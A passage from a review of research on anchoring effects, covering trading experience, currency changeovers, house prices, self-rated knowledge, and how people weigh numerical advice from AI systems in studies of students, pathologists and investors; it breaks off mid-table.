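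If this is right, experience might not remove an anchor. Someone who settles on a price because of a random number could keep making purchases consistent with it for years. In his discovered preference hypothesis, the economist Charles Plott proposed instead that people are often confused by an unfamiliar choice but learn what they want by choosing repeatedly and seeing the results.

Later experiments found weaker effects than the one in 2003. In 2004, Itamar Simonson and Aimee Drolet also used social security numbers and found a moderate effect on what people would pay for four common products, but no effect on what they would sell them for. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the 2003 procedure in 2012 and could not confirm its very strong effects, according to a passage Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. They said that working in a laboratory instead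 of a classroom might explain the difference.

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.27 (95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34). Schley and Weingarten's average for anchoring in general converts to a correlation of about 0.38. The more recent of the 53 studies tended to find smaller effects. The correlation averaged 0.21 for openly random anchors and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the good, such as the price another buyer had paid.

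One might expect anchoring to be weaker outside the laboratory, where people make real purchases, but Li and colleagues found the reverse:

| Setting | Average correlation | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.20 | 21 |
| Classroom | 0.31 | 17 |
| Field | 0.31 | 15 |

Li and colleagues' comparison of field and laboratory experiments does not show that market experience fails to protect people from anchoring. They counted any experiment outside the laboratory and classroom as a field experiment, whether or not its participants had traded the good before. In the study with the largest effect, a correlation above 0.8, members of the public said what they would pay for an environmental good that is not sold in shops. The difference between field and laboratory was also significant in only one of the five statistical models that Li and colleagues fitted.

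In one of the 53 studies, Jozef Bavolár (2017) reported that experience with a product did not affect anchoring. But people can use a product regularly without knowing its price, as when someone drinks wine every evening but leaves the shopping to somebody else.

### Football cards and peanuts

The best-known test of trading experience took place at sportscard shows in Virginia. Alevy, Landry and List (2008), in *Anchors Away*, recruited 78 professional dealers and 109 other visitors and gave each person either an unopened pack of American football cards or a large jar of peanuts. They chose cards because visitors expected to trade them. They chose peanuts because only dealers, who are offered all sorts of goods, might expect to trade peanuts at a card show.

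The participants wrote down the last three digits of their social security number and turned them into a price, so 123 became $1.23. They said whether they would sell the item back for that price, and then gave the lowest price they would accept. A coin toss decided which of the two answers counted. If it was the second, the researchers drew a price at random from a bag, and the participant sold at that price if it was at least as high as the one they had named. This meant that naming a false price couldn't get anyone a better deal.

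The table compares people whose social security digits were in the upper half with those in the lower half. The last column is the difference in their selling prices divided by the difference between the two halves' typical anchors.

| Group and good | Selling price, high digits | Selling price, low digits | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other visitors, cards | $3.69 | $3.64 | 0.01 |
| Dealers, cards | $3.62 | $3.97 | −0.07 |
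| Other visitors, peanuts | $4.54 | $4.02 | 0.12 |
| Dealers, peanuts | $5.36 | $5.50 | −0.02 |

Only the visitors with peanuts showed any sign of anchoring, and the evidence was weak (p = .30). The effect became marginally significant (p = .09) when Alevy and colleagues excluded people who gave contradictory answers, such as refusing $5 and then asking for $3.

Dealers therefore showed no anchoring on either good, but the experiment doesn't show that they were harder to anchor than the visitors. On the peanuts, the gap between the high and low groups was 52 cents for visitors and −14 cents for dealers. Selling prices varied by more than $2 between people, so the 66-cent difference between these gaps could easily be due to chance. The visitors were also experienced, with an average of about 14 years in the sportscard market, compared with about 18 for the dealers.

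A better comparison is between newcomers, the 14 participants with a year of experience or less, and everyone else. Among newcomers, the high-digit group asked for $6.00 on average and the low-digit group for $4.49 (p = .083). In a regression that controlled for age, education, gender and income, each extra dollar in a newcomer's anchor raised the selling price by about 54 cents, close to the typical human anchoring index. The anchor had a significantly larger effect on newcomers than on more experienced participants, among whom Alevy and colleagues found no reliable anchoring.

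This is the right kind of test, but it depends on 14 people, and leaving out one of them changed the p-value from .083 to .015. For this reason, the researchers did not treat the result as a formal finding. They also did not assign experience at random. Some newcomers will stop going to card shows, and if random numbers influence those people most, the veterans would look resistant even if the shows had taught them nothing. An experiment that paid a random half of newcomers to trade for several months would separate learning from selection.

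In the published version, *Field Experiments on Anchoring of Economic Valuations*, Alevy, Landry and List (2015) reach the same conclusion, that some consumers can be anchored in novel situations but there is no evidence of anchoring among experienced traders. In *Field Experiments in Markets*, Al-Ubaydli and List (2016) conclude more broadly that many anomalies in economic behaviour disappear when traders are experienced. List is an author of both papers, so their conclusions are not independent.

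Experience in the labour market may have a similar effect. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, asked people outside the usual student population how much they would need to be paid for a task. An anchor had significantly more influence on the wage demands of those with less work experience and less education. Familiarity with wages could explain the difference in work experience, but people with long careers also differ from people with short careers in many other ways.

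### What happens to an anchor when trading continues

Alevy and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether anchors affect actual trading prices. They recruited 240 people at the card shows and divided them into 15 sessions, each with 12 buyers new to the market and 4 dealers as sellers. The goods were old baseball cards that the researchers had made worthless to anyone else by drawing moustaches on them.

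Buyers received private notes with the most they could profitably pay for each card, and sellers received private notes with the least they could profitably accept. Supply and demand should have led to seven sales at a price of $13 or $14. After two practice rounds, the participants haggled for five periods of five minutes. Beforehand, the researchers announced that the first sale in an earlier, identical experiment had been at $18 in some sessions and at $9 in others.

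| Trading period | Average price after $18 | Average price after $9 | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17.10 | $10.00 | 0.79 |
| 2 | $15.90 | $11.10 | 0.53 |
| 3 | $14.40 | $13.40 | 0.11 |
| 4 | $14.10 | $14.10 | 0 |
| 5 | $13.80 | $13.50 | 0.03 |

The anchor's effect was very large at first but had nearly vanished after 15 minutes of trading. The anchor also reduced sales in the first period to about two cards, compared with seven in sessions without an anchor, because one side held out for an unrealistic price. People who held out earned nothing from that period, which gave them both the information and the motive to change their minds.

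When the researchers announced a new high or low price before every period, the announcements still stopped having an effect by the third period. This is perhaps the more impressive result, since participants had learned more from their own sales and were ignoring a new number that was supposed to inform them about the market.

The announced prices were informative, and it was reasonable to follow them until better information was available. Participants also knew from the notes exactly what a card was worth to them, so they were uncertain only about what others would pay. The experiment therefore shows that a market with quick feedback can correct prices, but it doesn't show that trading changes how people value things whose worth they have to judge for themselves. It also can't show whether experienced buyers would have done better in the first period, because all of the buyers were inexperienced.

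Repetition also seems to reduce anchoring in simulated house sales. In an experiment by Eric Cardella and Michael Seiler (2016), 66 pairs of undergraduates negotiated over a house, and very exact list prices led to the highest sale prices. Węgrzyn and Kuta (2024) report in *The effect of anchoring bias on the estimation of asking and transaction prices* that such effects generally faded as the students gained negotiating experience.

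### New money and old prices

When twelve European countries replaced their banknotes and coins with euros in 2002, shoppers knew the goods as well as before but were unfamiliar with prices in the new currency. In *Adapting to the Euro* (2003), Thomas Mussweiler and Birte Englich used the changeover to compare anchoring in price estimates in marks and in euros. Mattock reports their finding that people are more susceptible to anchors when they use an unfamiliar currency.

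This comparison is useful because it separates knowing about a product from knowing its price in a given unit. A German who had bought coffee every week for twenty years knew as much about coffee in January 2002 as before, but could have been easier to anchor in euros than in marks. Both the scale distortion account and Bayesian weighting would predict this.

Past experience can supply a misleading anchor. In *Psychological effects of the Euro*, Jonas, Greitemeyer and colleagues report five studies in Germany, which found that people estimated higher prices for consumer goods in euros than in marks, after conversion. A euro was worth nearly two marks, so a product that cost 100 marks should have cost about €51. Someone who starts from the familiar 100 and adjusts too little might say €60. The effect did not occur with other foreign currencies.

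*The impact of the euro on the consumer decision process* describes an experiment with 800 real buyers in France, where euro prices also affected how people processed and perceived prices. The bias was weaker among people with more experience of the euro. The researchers measured experience instead of inferring it, but they did not assign it at random, and people who adapted quickly may have been better with numbers to begin with.

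People learn prices faster when the prices are regular. *Learning the value of a new currency from prices* (2005) reports three laboratory experiments with 168 undergraduates. The students quickly learned what phone calls cost in a new currency when the price was proportional to the length of the call, but they were less accurate when calls of the same length had different prices. A shopper who buys the same litre of milk every week sees regular prices, while someone looking for a house sees irregular ones because no two houses are quite alike.

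### House sales

Researchers can use housing records to look for anchoring in large, real purchases, although the prices are not randomly assigned. In *A homeowner's dilemma*, Bucchianeri and Minson (2013) analysed more than 14,000 home sales, controlling for each property's features, location and sale date. They found that homes with higher starting prices sold for more, as anchoring would predict. For the average home, setting the starting price 10 to 20 percent too high raised the sale price by $117 to $163.

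Overpricing a $200,000 home by 10 percent adds $20,000 to the starting price, and a $117 rise in the sale price is only 0.6 percent of that. The anchoring index would be about 0.006, compared with 0.41 to 0.49 for the estate agents in Northcraft and Neale's experiment. One likely reason is that real buyers can look at other houses, take their time and walk away, while the agents could do none of these and had to name a figure.

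Starting prices also carry information, which makes the result harder to interpret. A seller may ask for more because of a new kitchen that may not appear in the records, or because they are in no hurry and willing to wait for a good offer. Bucchianeri and Minson concluded from further analyses that neither explanation was likely to account for their results. If either contributed to the results, the true anchoring effect is probably even smaller. Their estimate is an average across buyers, so it can't show whether experienced buyers were less affected than first-time buyers.

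People who move between regions provide a different test, because prices in their old region are a poor guide to what a house is worth in the new one. Uri Simonsohn and George Loewenstein found in 2006 that Americans who moved from expensive cities spent more on rent than people who moved to the same city from cheaper ones. Węgrzyn and Kuta note that the movers adjusted their spending as they got used to local prices, but that differences in wealth could explain part of the pattern.

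Saccarola (2026), in *Geographic Price Extrapolation, Learning, and Housing Search*, had much better data on wealth. Danish registers link every house sale from 1996 to 2017 to the buyer's tax records, so he could compare 257,222 purchases by movers with what local buyers paid for similar houses in the same area and quarter. He defined overpayment as the part of the price that house and local market characteristics did not explain.

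Movers from more expensive areas overpaid, and they overpaid more when the price gap was larger. The elasticity was 3.9 percent, so a buyer whose old area was 10 percent more expensive paid about 0.4 percent too much. For a one-standard-deviation drop in local prices between the old and new areas, the overpayment was about $11,300 on the median Danish house. Movers from cheaper areas paid only slightly more than locals, however cheap their old area had been.

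Saccarola attributes this asymmetry to the feedback that buyers get. Suppose that houses in a town sell for about $300,000. A buyer from an expensive city who thinks they are worth $330,000 makes an offer that the seller accepts, so the buyer never learns the local price. A buyer from a cheap area who offers $270,000 is turned down, keeps looking and learns it. The same could be true of experience in general, because a person who always overpays can complete many purchases without finding out.

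Saccarola tested several other explanations. To check whether movers from expensive places bought houses that were better in ways the registers miss, he compared sales of the same house to different buyers, and the pattern was just as strong. The results also held after he controlled for income and wealth, in case these movers were richer. They were stronger among former renters, who had no home to sell and so could not have been spending the money from a sale. People did not move at random, so some selection could remain, but it would have to produce overpayment in one direction only.

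He found the same influence among sellers. When only children inherited similar homes in the same place, those living in more expensive areas asked for more, were more likely to cut the price later and took longer to sell. They did not end up with more money, so in this case the market corrected their high asking prices.

These results are good evidence that past prices influence what people pay, but weaker evidence that experience reduces that influence. The pattern was less pronounced among older, wealthier and better educated buyers, who Saccarola suggests are likely to be more experienced and financially sophisticated. However, he did not report how many houses each person had bought, and older people differ from younger ones in many other ways. The comparison of renters with homeowners comes closer to measuring transaction experience, because owners have usually bought at least one home,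 while many renters have not. Counting each buyer's earlier purchases in the registers would be a more direct test, although a count that starts in 1996 would miss the early purchases of older buyers.

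## Self-rated familiarity, knowledge and confidence

Purchase records are hard to obtain, so researchers more often ask people to rate how much they know about a subject, usually on a scale from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9. A high rating can mean several things. Someone who rates their knowledge of house prices at 7 may know what houses sell for, may have read a lot about the housing market without remembering any prices, may feel sure of the estimate they have just given, or may like to think of themselves as well informed.

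### Ratings that follow the estimate

In the experiment on the number of countries in the United Nations, Wilson and colleagues asked students to rate, on 9-point scales, how knowledgeable they were about that number and how confident they were in their answer. The two ratings had an average correlation of 0.60 across their five studies, and the researchers averaged them into one knowledge score, so confidence made up half of that score.

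Among students with low scores, the anchor of 1,930 had a moderate effect (a correlation of 0.32). The correlation was 0.37 for those who had compared the number with the count of countries and 0.25 for those who had compared it with the number of local doctors, but this difference could be due to chance. Students with high scores showed no effect, and their estimates were fairly close to the true figure of 159. The scores therefore seem to have reflected some real knowledge. Among the 60 people whom Lieder and colleagues later recruited to simulate this experiment, those who claimed to know more also gave typical answers much nearer the truth.

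The result is less secure because the students rated themselves after answering. Suppose 100 students know equally little and would all answer about 150 without an anchor. The anchor happens to pull half of them up to 500 and leaves the rest at 150. If the students who answered 500 find their answer odd and rate themselves as unsure, the low raters will show an anchoring effect of 350 countries and the high raters none, even though everyone started with the same knowledge.

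In their other four studies, Wilson and colleagues excluded anyone whose score was above the midpoint, which removed between 9 and 20 percent of participants. Including them mostly made little difference, but in some cases it weakened the anchoring effect, as one would expect if these people knew more.

### How people see their own resistance

Wilson and colleagues also asked students how much the number had influenced their own answer and other people's, on a scale where 5 meant no effect. In the study with the identification numbers, the average rating was 5.22 for themselves and 5.43 for others, so they thought others were slightly more affected.

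In one study, 408 students estimated the number of doctors in the phone book, and most of them also read a warning that a number in one's head can affect later answers. None of the warnings removed the anchoring effect. The students warned latest gave the highest ratings of other people's susceptibility, about 6, but students' average rating of their own stayed near 5.2 whatever warning they had read. As in the study with the identification numbers, even those who reported no influence were anchored.

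In a study of 58 students, some could win a dinner for the most accurate estimate of the number of doctors, and the others for an answer to a different question. The anchor affected both groups' estimates about equally, but the first group thought it had influenced them less than other people, and the second group thought it had influenced them more. This suggests that wanting to be accurate can make people feel less influenced by an anchor without reducing its effect, but the finding is tentative because only 22 of these students had seen an anchor and rated its influence.

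Although these questions were about influence rather than knowledge, people who overrate their resistance to it may also overrate what they know. If so, a high knowledge rating would partly measure self-image.

### Comparing ratings with a test

Researchers can check whether self-ratings reflect actual knowledge by also testing the same people. Smith and colleagues did this in the first study of *Knowledge matters*. Anchors had less influence on people who rated their knowledge higher, and also on people who did better on an objective measure of knowledge. Self-image can't explain the test result, and the agreement between the two measures makes it more likely that the ratings also reflected knowledge.

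In their second study, Americans and Indians tended to resist anchors better on questions about their own country, a comparison that doesn't depend on how people rate themselves.

The third study compared each person's results across subjects and found that people were less influenced by anchors in subjects they knew better. Comparisons between people can mislead because people use rating scales differently. Suppose Anna rates her knowledge of football at 9 and of geography at 6, while the more modest Ben gives himself 5 and 2. Both have an anchoring index of 0.2 on football and 0.5 on geography. Comparing Anna's geography with Ben's football would suggest that higher ratings go with stronger anchoring, but within each person the higher rating goes with the weaker effect. Comparing subjects within a person also rules out general stubbornness or self-praise as an explanation, because each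 person brings the same tendency to every subject.

### Learning without noticing

People's ratings of their own knowledge may not fully reflect what a lesson has taught them. In Smith's experiments on African populations, students rated their knowledge after the lesson but before seeing any anchor, so the anchors could not have affected the ratings. In the first experiment, students who had studied populations rated their knowledge of country populations 3.00 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.55 for students who had studied capitals. The average for the students who had studied populations was below the middle of the scale, even though they were well protected against anchoring.

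Students who rated themselves higher were also less anchored. The correlation between the rating and the size of the anchoring effect was −0.37 for countries on the study list and −0.36 for new ones. This looks like good evidence for self-ratings, but the lesson had raised the ratings and weakened the anchors, which would produce a correlation by itself. Having studied populations correlated at 0.56 with the ratings and at −0.65 with the anchoring effect for countries on the list. If a student's rating revealed nothing except which list they had studied, it should correlate with the anchoring effect at:

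0.56 × (−0.65) = −0.36

That almost exactly matches the observed figure. The same calculation gives −0.33 for the new countries. So among students who had taken the same lesson, those who felt they knew more were probably not much harder to anchor than the others.

In the second experiment, which taught figures and rankings separately, students rated their knowledge of African countries in general, how the countries compare in size, "the specific population values that African countries tend to be", and capital cities. Students who had studied the figures without knowing which country each belonged to did not rate their knowledge of population values significantly higher than students who had studied capitals, yet the anchors influenced them less. They may have taken "specific population values" to mean the population of each country, which they knew they didn't know. With only about 26 students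 in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest rise in their ratings.

By contrast, the students who had learned only the ranking rated their knowledge of how countries compare much higher than the untaught students did, and their general knowledge slightly higher (p = .06), but anchors influenced both groups about equally. People can therefore truthfully report knowing more about a subject even when what they have learned doesn't protect them from anchoring.

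Across all the groups, self-rated knowledge of population values predicted weaker anchoring (p = .04), but self-rated general knowledge (p = .45) and knowledge of how countries compare (p = .88) did not. This suggests that a question about typical values is more useful than a broad one. However, the lesson may again have produced part of the link, because the students who had seen each country with its population gave the highest ratings.

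### Confidence about the range and confidence about the item

A person may be sure how tall skyscrapers can get but unsure about the Petronas Towers in Kuala Lumpur, or the other way round. Egidi and Hasson (2009), in *A meta-cognitive account for the impact of implausible suggestions on estimations*, tried to separate these two kinds of confidence. They first had 40 students at Stony Brook University estimate either the largest value in a category, such as the number of storeys in the tallest skyscraper ever built, or the value for a particular item, and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then chose three categories for which students were relatively confident about the largest value and three for which they were less confident. In each category they picked one item that students felt surer about and one they felt less sure about. For the top speed of cars, for example, these were the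 BMW Z4 and the Pontiac Solstice.

Other students then saw implausibly high anchors, set either one or four standard deviations above the average estimate of the largest value. For example, if students' estimates for the fastest car averaged 200 miles per hour, with a standard deviation of 25, the anchors for an ordinary sports car would be 225 and 300.

In the first experiment, which used only the less familiar items, 186 students said whether they agreed with the anchor and, if not, gave their own estimate. The more extreme anchor had less effect in the categories with higher confidence (p < .05). In the second experiment, 154 students answered the usual question of whether the value was more or less than the anchor. Higher confidence about the largest value was again associated with weaker anchoring (p < .01).

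Confidence about a particular item did not help in the same way. Anchors had a stronger effect on the item that inspired less confidence in one of the six categories, and on the item that inspired more in another. In the categories with lower confidence, students gave higher estimates for the items they felt surer about, although all the anchors were too high. Egidi and Hasson suggest that people feel confident about the BMW because information about it comes to mind easily, and they mistake this ease for knowing its top speed. One would expect this if some people's familiarity ratings reflect recognition of a name.

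The evidence is limited because the researchers compared three questions with three others on quite different topics. The more confident set covered cars, films and skyscrapers, while the less confident set covered votes on women's rights laws, newspaper sections and deaths in natural disasters. Students were also not very confident about either set, with average ratings of 2.58 and 1.90 out of 7. Because a separate group gave the ratings, the experiments show which questions are more prone to anchoring but can't show which people are.

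The anchoring effect was surprisingly large, given that students were supposed to find every anchor implausible. In the second experiment, their estimates averaged 0.93 standard deviations above the supposed maximum after the lower anchors and 2.45 after the higher ones, for an anchoring index of about 0.5 (1.52/3). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people adjust from an anchor and stop at the edge of their plausible range, unless the students were too unsure of the maximum to have a clear limit to that range.

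A third experiment, with 167 students, used agreement instead of confidence to measure knowledge. Egidi and Hasson counted a question as better known if the first group's estimates varied less relative to their average. The anchors had almost the same effect whether or not a question was better known by this measure. Agreement is a doubtful measure of knowledge, though. If everyone guessed about 100 with little conviction, the estimates would vary less than if half the group were certain of 50 and half of 150, but only in the second case would people have firm beliefs to weigh against the anchor.

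### Judging what one has just done

People ought to be most familiar with their own recent actions. *What have I just done?* reports six experiments in which participants did something, judged whether they had done it more or fewer times than an anchor, and then estimated how many times they had done it. In one, students followed the experimenter up 23 stairs and answered the questions as soon as they had closed the door at the top. In another, people online solved 22 simple sums, and the researchers kept only those who got every sum right.

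| Task and true number | Anchors | Estimate after low anchor | Estimate after high anchor | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams received, 20 | 10 and 30 | 17.8 | 22.5 | 0.23 |
| Sums solved, 22 | 11 and 33 | 16.5 | 29.2 | 0.58 |
| Sums solved, 22 | −128 and 172 | 19.7 | 24.1 | 0.01 |
| Stairs climbed, 23 | 11 and 35 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 0.34 |
| Stairs climbed, 23 | −31 and 77 | 25.3 | 34.5 | 0.09 |
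| Mazes completed, 18 | 9 and 27 | 13.0 | 18.6 | 0.31 |

The anchors shifted estimates in every experiment, including the two with impossible negative numbers. Without an anchor, the average estimate for the stairs was 23.2, almost exactly right, yet the anchors moved estimates by several steps in each direction.

The maze experiment tested whether knowing one's own behaviour protects against anchoring. Students came in pairs, and a coin toss decided who solved 18 mazes and who watched. The anchors influenced solvers and watchers about equally (p = .371 for the interaction between role and anchor, including a group without an anchor). The researchers had expected solvers to resist the anchors better, because people usually remember information about themselves well.

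This doesn't show that knowledge is useless, because solving a maze may teach a person very little about how many mazes they have solved. The watcher saw the same mazes and had nothing else to do, so may have found it easier to keep track of the number. Each combination of role and anchor also had only about 32 students. The experiments show that being familiar with an event is different from knowing a quantity connected with it. For example, a commuter who has climbed the same stairs for ten years could fairly call them very familiar without knowing how many there are.

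### When a rating can stand in for knowledge

Self-ratings are most useful for comparing large groups or comparing subjects within the same person. The link between higher ratings and weaker anchoring in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* is an example of the first use. Ratings are much less useful for predicting which individuals will resist. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that scores for how easily each person is anchored are mostly unreliable. Unreliable measures weaken a correlation in a predictable way:

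observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the anchoring scores)

If the true correlation is −0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the observed correlation will be about −0.14, which a study of 100 people would usually miss. A null result like the one in Smith's dissertation is therefore weak evidence against self-ratings.

Ratings can mislead when the groups being compared have different standards. An estate agent who compares herself with her colleagues may give herself a 5, and so may a first-time buyer who has spent a month looking at listings. Confidence can mislead too. In the shoplifting experiment, the junior lawyers were much surer of their sentences than the students were, but on the whole the prosecutor's demand influenced them at least as much.

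A rating is more likely to reflect useful knowledge if people give it before they see the anchor and if the question is about typical values rather than the subject as a whole. Even then, it will understate the knowledge of people like the students who had seen only a list of unlabelled populations and did not realise how much they had learned from it.

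## Numerical advice from AI systems

An AI system's estimate of a house price or a patient's risk usually draws on data from many similar cases. People who move towards it often become more accurate, and ignoring it may be the bigger mistake. A shift towards an AI estimate is therefore not evidence of bias in the way that a shift towards a random number is.

How far someone should move depends on how accurate they are, how accurate the AI is, and whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, an expert (standard deviation 5 points) should give an adviser (10 points) a weight of only 0.2, while a novice (20 points) should give 0.8. But a doctor and an AI that examine the same scan don't err independently, because a blurred patch can mislead both. If s and a are the standard deviations of the person's and the AI's errors, and ρ is the correlation between them,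 then:

best weight on the AI = (s² − ρsa) / (s² + a² − 2ρsa)

If each person's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's, the best weight on the AI's advice falls to 0 for the expert and rises to 1 for the novice. The expert should then ignore the AI and the novice should copy it, though an onlooker might think the expert stubborn and the novice gullible.

People rarely know any of these quantities, so they have to judge an AI by what others say about its accuracy and by how well it has done so far. A dispute over the best-known experiments on anchoring and AI is about what the researchers told participants.

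### Predicting which students will pass

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, which appeared in a journal in 2022, were among the first to apply the anchoring label to AI advice. They modelled a person who combines three things: prior beliefs, the evidence in front of them and the AI's prediction. In simplified form:

final odds = (odds from own evidence)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

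If all three exponents are 1, the person gives everything the weight it deserves. Rastogi and colleagues defined anchoring bias as a β above 1, which means the person gives the AI's prediction too much weight.

In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. Because the task was a choice between two answers rather than a numerical estimate, the researchers measured anchoring by how often participants agreed with the AI. They told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate and had them practise on 15 cases chosen to match that figure. In the 36 test cases, the AI was right only 58 percent of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its correct predictions to see whether participants would notice. Participants disagreed with 48 percent of the reversed predictions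 when they had 10 seconds per case and 67 percent when they had 25 seconds.

A second experiment with 479 workers used an AI that lacked three of the ten facts, so people had information it didn't. People working alone were right 61.9 percent of the time, the AI about 60 percent, and the four groups that saw its predictions between 61 and 61.9 percent. But on cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone were right 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent for three of the groups with the AI. The fourth group, which had extra time on these cases and could see that the AI's confidence was low, was right 43.8 percent of the time. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that anchoring bias harms decisions when the AI is wrong.

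### Is following the AI a bias?

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, argues that “anchoring bias” is the wrong label for participants' use of an AI's advice. They had heard that the AI was 85 percent accurate and had seen it perform that well in practice, so they had good reason to follow it. Collins suggests treating the AI's prediction as a prior, a reasonable starting belief, rather than an anchor.

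If someone who is right 62 percent of the time thinks a student will pass, the odds of a pass are about 1.6 to 1. If an AI that is right 85 percent of the time predicts a fail, that is evidence of about 5.7 to 1 the other way. Assuming independent errors, the combined odds are about 3.5 to 1 in favour of a fail, so the person should switch. If the AI is right only 58 percent of the time, its prediction is evidence of only about 1.4 to 1, so a pass is still slightly more likely and the person should not switch. Participants who switched were therefore responding sensibly to false information about the AI's accuracy.

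Collins also points out that people can avoid being misled by a wrong prediction only by ignoring the AI altogether, and then they lose its help when it is right. In the second experiment, the groups with the AI did much better than people working alone when its prediction was correct. Conditions that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly varied.

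Collins argues more broadly that people usually move too far from good models. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in which participants could choose to use a statistical model's forecasts. Those who could alter ten of the forecasts made them worse on average, while those who could adjust each forecast by a limited amount did about as well as the model alone. Collins also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks. He suspects that if the AI in the student experiments had really been 85 percent accurate, researchers would have complained that people anchored on it too little.

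Part of the original argument still holds, because Rastogi and colleagues counted following the AI as bias only when people gave it too much weight. But their measure, the rate of agreement, can't distinguish a β of 1 from a β of 2 unless one knows how much weight the AI deserved.

They could also point out that people disagreed with the reversed predictions more often when they had more time, which the claim about the AI's accuracy can't explain because every participant had heard it. But people can learn more from a student's record in 25 seconds than in 10, which gives them better evidence to weigh against the AI's prediction. The result is therefore as consistent with sensible weighting as with insufficient adjustment. It was also barely significant, and Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time pressure on ordinary anchoring.

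*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, examines "algorithmic sensitivity", or whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. Suppose two equally accurate versions of a model give an applicant 60 and 70. If the admissions officer's decision depends on which version the college happened to use, an arbitrary difference has affected it, whether or not the model is generally right. Experiments with high and low anchors use similar logic. Such an effect doesn't prove that the officer was irrational, because someone who sees only one score may be wise to give it some weight. To show bias, researchers would also have to show that the officer gave the score too much weight, given what the officer knew.

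### Pathologists and tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues studied an estimate that pathologists make routinely, the percentage of cells in a tissue sample that are tumour cells. They make it because genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour DNA to work. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and 15 of them had more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage for 20 images without help, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round.

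The study used a real AI, which was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. With its help, the participants' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

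Average reliance was 0.51, so final estimates were on average about as far from the AI's estimate as from the participant's own first estimate. However, reliance ignores the direction of the change. A pathologist who first estimates 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and then answers 30 has moved away from the AI's estimate, which gives a weight of advice of −0.5 but a reliance of 0.25.

The researchers therefore also fitted a regression that predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the AI's. The coefficients show how much each contributed:

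| Estimates included | Coefficient for own first estimate | Coefficient for AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Without the countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With the countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the first estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the first estimate | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Pathologists gave their own judgement slightly more weight than the AI's, but the difference nearly disappeared when a countdown put them under time pressure. Average reliance on the AI was also higher with the countdown than without it (0.54 against 0.48, p = .017). The pathologists seem to have followed good advice much more than bad, but even bad advice had some influence.

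These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. Every participant had its help in the second round, so the study can't show how much their estimates would have changed without it. Suppose the true value is 50, a pathologist first says 40, and the AI says 55. If the pathologist ignores the AI, looks again and correctly says 50, the formula gives a reliance of 10/15, or 0.67. This problem is especially likely to affect the last two rows of the table. When the AI was closer to the truth, the pathologist's first estimate was often unusually poor, and a second look would tend to move it towards the truth and therefore towards the AI's estimate. Hurried first estimates were also less accurate, which could explain part of the effect of the countdown.

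Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often participants moved to the AI's side of a 25 percent threshold, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. This happened in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates. The change corrected an error in 29 of them and turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in the other 38. The researchers call these 38 cases, about 7 percent of the assisted estimates, automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. The AI made estimates more accurate on average, but it moved people to the wrong side of this clinically important threshold slightly more often than to the right side.

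More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale from under 5 years of experience to over 15 (p < .001), or about 0.18 from bottom to top. Only two participants had under 5 years of experience, so this mostly compares specialists with different amounts of experience rather than experts with novices. More experienced specialists would be right to rely on the AI less if their own estimates were more accurate, but Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experience may also lead people to neglect good advice.

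How confidence was related to reliance on the AI depended on when participants rated it. On a five-point scale, each extra point of confidence in the unassisted estimate went with 0.03 less reliance (p = .050), while each extra point of confidence in the assisted estimate went with 0.08 more (p < .001). Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI follow it more closely. It is at least as likely that settling on an answer close to the AI's makes people surer of it. Wilson and colleagues' knowledge ratings have the same problem, because students also gave them after their estimates.

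### Investors and a ranking chosen in advance

The investment study in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) used advice that was closer to an arbitrary anchor. In it, 240 Americans who had invested in shares before ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for its own ranking, and then ranked them again. The researchers had chosen the chatbot's ranking in advance by rotating through all six possible orders, so it reflected no judgement about which company was best. Participants learned this only at the end.

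Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company was out of position, so the distance could range from 0 for identical rankings to 4. On average, participants started 2.65 from the chatbot's ranking and ended about 1.2 closer to it, a little under half of the distance. Forty-seven percent changed their ranking.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers compared the 152 people who described themselves as beginner or intermediate investors with the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert:

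| Measure | Lower expertise | Higher expertise | p after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
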